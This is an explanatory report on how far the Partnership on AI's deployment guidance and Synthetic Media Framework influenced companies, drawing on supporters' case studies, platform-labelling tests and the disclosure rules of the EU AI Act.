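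In *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), Microsoft publicly gave the White House commitments more weight than PAI's guidance. It connected each of its recent steps to those commitments, including new staff for its red team and automatic labels on AI images, and listed its work on PAI's guidance as a way of advancing them.

Some of the practices were older than either document. Microsoft started its AI red team in 2018. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review the most capable models before release, and Microsoft pointed out that this was well ahead of any regulation or outside commitment. Meta wrote that the White House commitments reflected things it had been building into its products for years. Companies have an interest in saying they were responsible all along, but if these accounts are even partly true, neither PAI nor the White House can take credit for the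 practices concerned.

The law has since given companies another reason to disclose information about their models. The European Union's AI Act places binding requirements on model providers, and a code of practice describes how they can meet them. Companies that signed the code scored above the average in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This is weak evidence that the code worked, because the more open companies may have been more willing to sign. But the interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggest that legal duties matter, because developers often gave disclosures a low priority unless the disclosures helped to sell a product or comply with regulation.

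The best way to detect PAI's influence would be to look for a practice that companies had little other reason to adopt. The pre-systems card, the most unusual of the guidelines, is a good candidate, but neither of PAI's progress reports covers it.

### OpenAI and the data-worker guidelines

The clearest link between PAI and a company's conduct is OpenAI's commitment to follow PAI's older guidelines on data workers for GPT-4 and later versions. PAI has shown nothing as specific for the deployment guidance.

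This case shows that a large model provider will sometimes adopt PAI's recommendations. It cannot show that the deployment guidance had the same effect, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before the guidance existed. The guidance also covers the treatment of data workers, so OpenAI could follow that part just by keeping its earlier commitment.

The commitment's effect on workers is harder to establish. In its first progress report, PAI found low adoption of several processes, including reporting on labour. In the 2026 report, PAI found that providers had published work on risks to entry-level jobs but no research on the abuse of workers or the sourcing of labour.

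### Access Now's resignation and PAI's reply

Some critics doubted PAI's influence long before it published the deployment guidance. Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, the group wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also had not seen PAI get companies to consult civil society systematically, and it thought civil society's role within PAI was shrinking.

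The group's second complaint was that PAI had taken no position on banning facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) points out that PAI's members included both civil liberties groups campaigning for such bans and two of the best-known sellers of the technology, Amazon and Microsoft. An organisation that seeks consensus among those members was unlikely to call for a ban. In June 2020, during nationwide protests, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police, but PAI probably didn't cause this, since it had been silent on the subject.

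Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director at the time, replied that changing an industry takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft joining a deepfake detection challenge. She also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies that had taken part.

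Access Now's letter is one member's account of one year, and it was written before PAI had any guidance on foundation models. Access Now also wanted firmer rules than a voluntary body could offer, so modest changes would probably have disappointed it. But neither Lyons's reply nor PAI's 2023 annual report gave outsiders enough detail to check whether companies had changed. The later progress reports are a real improvement because they name the providers and set out the processes, and because PAI published the results even though they were mostly poor.

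In July 2026, PAI announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a digital platform where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy and what effect it has. An annual report will assess these records. Finlay said in the announcement that the responsible AI field has principles but lacks proof (Partnership on AI, 2026).

The hub will depend on what organisations choose to submit, and PAI's partners are helping to pay for it. PAI calls the annual report independent, but its independence will depend largely on whether its assessors can check the submissions and publish unfavourable findings about funders. PAI named two early contributors, BBC StoryWorks and a New America series on AI for middle powers, and neither is a model provider. The public will get access in spring 2027, more than three years after PAI released the deployment guidance.

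## The Synthetic Media Framework, its signatories and their case studies

PAI launched the Synthetic Media Framework on 27 February 2023, eight months before the deployment guidance. Organisations can formally sign on to the framework as supporters, and PAI required each supporter to publish an account of how it had applied the framework to a real decision. These accounts show in more detail how companies used PAI's advice than anything PAI has published about the deployment guidance.

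### What PAI asks of toolmakers, creators and distributors

The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* has 20 practices for images, audio and video, and concentrates on material realistic enough to pass as genuine. PAI developed it with more than 50 organisations for three audiences: "builders", who make the tools; creators, who make media with them; and distributors, who publish or host the results. It gives separate advice to two kinds of distributor, media organisations and social media platforms, because platforms mostly host other people's posts.

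Most of the practices concern consent or disclosure:

| Audience | Consent | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers | No specific practice | Give users ways to disclose; make best efforts to embed signals in the media that the tools produce |
| Creators | Explain how they obtained informed consent from the people shown, except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work | Disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them would change how people see the content |
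| Media organisations | Make sure that the creator and the people shown have agreed to publication | Disclose synthetic content from others when they confidently detect it; label and explain harmful fakes when reporting on them |
| Social media platforms | No specific practice | Disclose synthetic content from users when they confidently detect it; label, demote or remove harmful fakes |

Direct disclosure is a label, caption or spoken statement that the audience can see or hear. Indirect disclosure is a signal inside the file. For example, an image generator can attach a record of a picture's origin using C2PA, a technical standard for signed metadata. When someone posts the picture, a platform's software can read the record and display an "AI-generated" label, which is direct disclosure. The label depends on the toolmaker attaching the record, the record surviving until the picture is posted,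 and the platform checking for it. PAI acknowledged in the framework that making such signals durable was an open research problem.

PAI describes consent as one of the framework's core concepts, so the two gaps in the table are surprising. PAI's list of 14 harms that everyone should try to reduce includes sexual images made without consent, but PAI does not ask a voice-cloning company, for instance, to check that the speaker has agreed. In 2025 it recommended that toolmakers and platforms seek consent too.

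### The 18 supporters and what they signed

The Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* names the ten launch supporters: Adobe, the BBC, the dating app Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, the AI video companies D-ID and Synthesia, OpenAI, the voice-cloning company Respeecher, TikTok, and the human rights group WITNESS. Meta and Microsoft joined on 14 June 2023, according to the Partnership's *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action* (2023), and Google followed on 14 July. The last five, as the Partnership's *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* records, were Code for Africa, Meedan, Thorn, Truepic and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which brought the total to the 18 in the annual report. X, Pinterest and the image generator Midjourney are not among them.

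A supporter agreed to join a PAI group that discusses synthetic media, attend one or two meetings in 2023, and contribute a case study every year. PAI does not audit or certify supporters, and it lists no penalty for ignoring the practices. It describes the framework as "a constitution, not a set of laws". Supporters therefore promised to take part and report, which is weaker than promising to comply. Truepic (2023), which makes tools for authenticating media, blurred this difference when it announced that supporters "commit to responsibly developing, creating, sharing, and identifying synthetic media".

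Even the duty to report became lighter. It was yearly at first, but PAI later described it as a commitment to a single in-depth study, possibly because the first round had taken its staff and the supporters "enormous effort". The framework's website lists 19 case studies, one from each supporter and one from PAI. Under the yearly duty, the launch supporters should each have produced at least two by early 2025.

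The annual report states that ten case studies had been developed. PAI published them on 12 March 2024, along with its own study of synthetic media in elections. On 19 November, it released five more from Meta, Microsoft, Truepic, Thorn and researchers at Stanford, bringing the total to 16, including its own (Partnership on AI, 2024). Google, Meedan and Code for Africa supplied the last three, and PAI published a synthesis of the cases from all 18 supporters in June 2025.

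### OpenAI's image detector

OpenAI put its image generator DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT in September 2023. *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), the company's case study for the Partnership on AI, describes how it compared three ways to identify the images later. Metadata was cheap and, in principle, open to everyone, but anybody could remove it by taking a screenshot. Watermarks were also fairly easy to evade. OpenAI decided to start with a classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether DALL·E made an image.

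In early internal tests, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on unaltered images and more than 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping. OpenAI did not separately report how often the classifier wrongly attributed other images to DALL·E. Most images online do not come from DALL·E, so even a low error rate could lead to many false accusations. OpenAI had already released a detector for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrawn it that July because of its low accuracy and concerns that people would rely on it for important decisions.

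The case study's title is misleading because a classifier doesn't build anything into an image. The public also cannot use the classifier unless OpenAI gives them access, and OpenAI had not yet launched it even for selected testers when it wrote the study.

OpenAI called the practices for toolmakers "broadly instructive" but complained that PAI had not discussed their downsides. It found no guidance in the framework on whether to put a durable method ahead of one that everyone could use, or on who should have access to a detector. It also cited other reasons to act, including the White House commitments of July 2023, which covered watermarks or other ways of showing where AI media came from, and its goal of keeping up with other companies' commitments.

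In early 2024, before the study came out, OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images, as it later said when backing a European code on AI content. This brought the company closer to PAI's practice of embedding signals, but OpenAI had just described metadata as easy to evade, and the study does not explain why it changed its approach.

### Two broadcasters and a hidden face

The BBC and CBC News both considered using AI to hide interviewees' identities. The BBC did so, and CBC News decided against it. The BBC's documentary *I'm An Alcoholic: Inside Recovery* featured members of Alcoholics Anonymous, who traditionally stay anonymous. Blurring so many faces would have weakened the film and might have made the interviewees look like criminals. The producers instead obtained the interviewees' consent and replaced their faces using AI, as the Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face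 swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024) describes. The narrator explained this at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. The BBC found that these disclosures added no cost.

In its summary of the case, the Partnership on AI wrote that the BBC had managed this "by applying the Framework". But the film aired on 7 December 2022, nearly 12 weeks before the framework's launch. The BBC had contributed to the framework, so some of its staff may have known the draft, but openness with audiences was already part of its editorial policy. The case study is more convincing about the period after the broadcast, when the BBC used the framework to review its decision and start developing guidance for its programme-makers.

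CBC's case involved a teacher who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to romance fraud and had not told his family. A local news team found software that could turn his interview into footage of a virtual man with a different face and voice but the same emotions. CBC's standards office refused to let the team use it, for reasons given in the Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024). The office did not know how the software company would handle the footage, and the invented face might have resembled a real person. Viewers might also have judged the teacher's character by a face that was not his, even with a label on screen. CBC News later ruled out AI-generated voices and likenesses for confidential sources.

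The Partnership on AI and CBC again described the framework's role differently. The Partnership wrote that it had given CBC guidance specific to AI. CBC acknowledged that the framework covered some of its concerns, but wrote that the principles it applied were "entirely contained" in its own journalistic standards, which were stricter.

Both decisions are compatible with the framework, because PAI asks for consent and disclosure but does not say when an artificial face is justified. The broadcasters disagreed mainly about whether viewers would understand what they were seeing. The BBC had not studied its audience's reaction and CBC had no data, so a fairly simple test with viewers would have helped both. The BBC also left open whether a face swap could change someone's race, and whether making anonymity easy might lead journalists to grant it to people who should speak openly.

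### Meta's labels for edited media

Meta's case study is about how much AI editing should trigger a label. Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts in May 2024, and found that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who posted it. The Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* reports that the company changed the wording to "AI info". The change followed a widespread backlash, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024). The new label no longer implies that AI made a real photograph, but it is vaguer, since it can apply to both an AI-generated scene and a lightly retouched portrait.

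PAI's framework supports labelling in general, but Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) traces the company's labelling policy more directly to its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. After considering a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, the Board recommended labelling such material instead of removing it.

PAI's early findings from the second round of case studies help to explain Meta's problem. *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* reports that one organisation found most AI edits on a social media platform were cosmetic or artistic. It also reports that, according to a platform, many people did not know they had used AI, which makes it hard to rely on them to label their own posts. PAI did not name the source of either finding, so both may have come from Meta.

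PAI's proposed solution was to define "material" edits, meaning those that change what a viewer would understand. PAI conceded in *Towards Responsible AI Content* that a complete definition was probably impossible because so much depends on context. For example, correcting the colours in a photograph is usually harmless, but changing a politician's skin colour is not. PAI was still calling for industry-wide thresholds in June 2025, so the question that caused Meta's difficulty remained open.

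Google's broader objection to simple labels was that if some pictures carry an AI label, people may assume that all the others are genuine. According to the Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, Google therefore wanted to show people more context, such as an image's age and where else it appears. Microsoft similarly showed users of LinkedIn, its professional network, details from an image's C2PA record.

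Labels are also little use against people who intend harm. Thorn, a child safety group, and the Stanford researchers examined AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Labels may help investigators in these cases but do not undo the harm. Their work led PAI to recommend preventive measures when companies train, release and host models. Code for Africa studied a political party's May 2024 AI-generated video of a burning South African flag. Its recommendations included full disclosure of AI content and better training for newsrooms. PAI admitted that these recommendations could not have stopped anyone from making or sharing the video.

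### What the case studies are worth as evidence

The supporters wrote their own case studies and mostly chose what to write about, so a company could leave out a decision that embarrassed it. *From Principles to Practices* (2024), the Partnership on AI's analysis of the first 11 cases, acknowledged that the level of detail varied even though PAI had pressed for more. PAI also had a financial tie to some of the writers, since a fund run by Microsoft and OpenAI awarded it a grant.

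The studies are still useful because they record decisions that outsiders rarely see. Audiences could not have learned of CBC's refusal from its broadcasts, and few people outside OpenAI would have known why it first preferred a detector to metadata. The supporters' complaints about gaps in the framework are especially credible because they appear in documents meant to show its value.

PAI conceded that companies often use voluntary rules to hold off regulation, and said the reporting requirement was meant to add some accountability. The requirement did add some, but a case study of one decision cannot show whether a company followed the practices the rest of the time.

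There is little evidence that the framework changed a decision. The clearest example comes from D-ID, which used AI to recreate murdered victims of domestic violence for a campaign. In the Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, the company said the framework had guided it in consulting the victims' families, who also helped to write the scripts. The company describes a specific effect, but does so in a message of support in a press release.

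The Partnership on AI's June 2025 synthesis, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, makes wider claims. It lists improvements, such as a dating app getting better at authenticating profiles, but gives no before-and-after figures. Its recommendations are more cautious, and in them PAI describes the 18 cases as a "limited sample".

The cases do not seem to have changed the framework much either. In March 2024 PAI listed several likely revisions, including using more than one disclosure method and setting a clearer threshold for when media is synthetic enough to need a label. The text on the framework's website includes neither, although the same page lists all 19 case studies.

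### Testing the platforms

Journalists at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how well platforms label AI content by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in 2025. Indicator reported in October that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Four of the five platforms are run by supporters of PAI's framework: Meta (Instagram), Microsoft (LinkedIn), Google (YouTube) and TikTok.

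In a second test in March 2026, for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. All three toolmakers are supporters, so this was close to a direct test of PAI's recommendation that toolmakers embed signals and platforms turn them into labels.

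LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata. But Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had marked its images using IPTC's standard, so the other companies seem to have failed to read the metadata or act on it. PAI had called for common standards for this reason.

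These results do not prove that the supporters broke the framework's terms. PAI asks platforms to disclose synthetic content only when they "confidently detect" it, so a platform that detects little can apply few labels and still comply. This is a serious weakness in the practice, because a platform can comply without trying hard to detect synthetic content.

The tests also provide no evidence that signing made a platform better at labelling. Pinterest and LinkedIn were the two best performers in March 2026, and Pinterest was the only one of the five platforms that had not signed. But one non-signatory is too few for a proper comparison, and Indicator did not measure labelling before the framework existed.

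Detectors like the one OpenAI described have not solved the problem. In August 2026, Indicator looked for them at 13 companies, found six, and fooled all but one.

### Disclosure duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act now makes some disclosure compulsory. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. These duties resemble PAI's indirect and direct disclosure, respectively, but regulators can fine companies that ignore them.

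Meta signed the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content five days before Article 50 became binding in August 2026, PPC Land reported. The voluntary code calls for specific labels on AI content, among other measures, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop*. If platforms start labeling more AI content, it will be harder to tell whether PAI's framework contributed.
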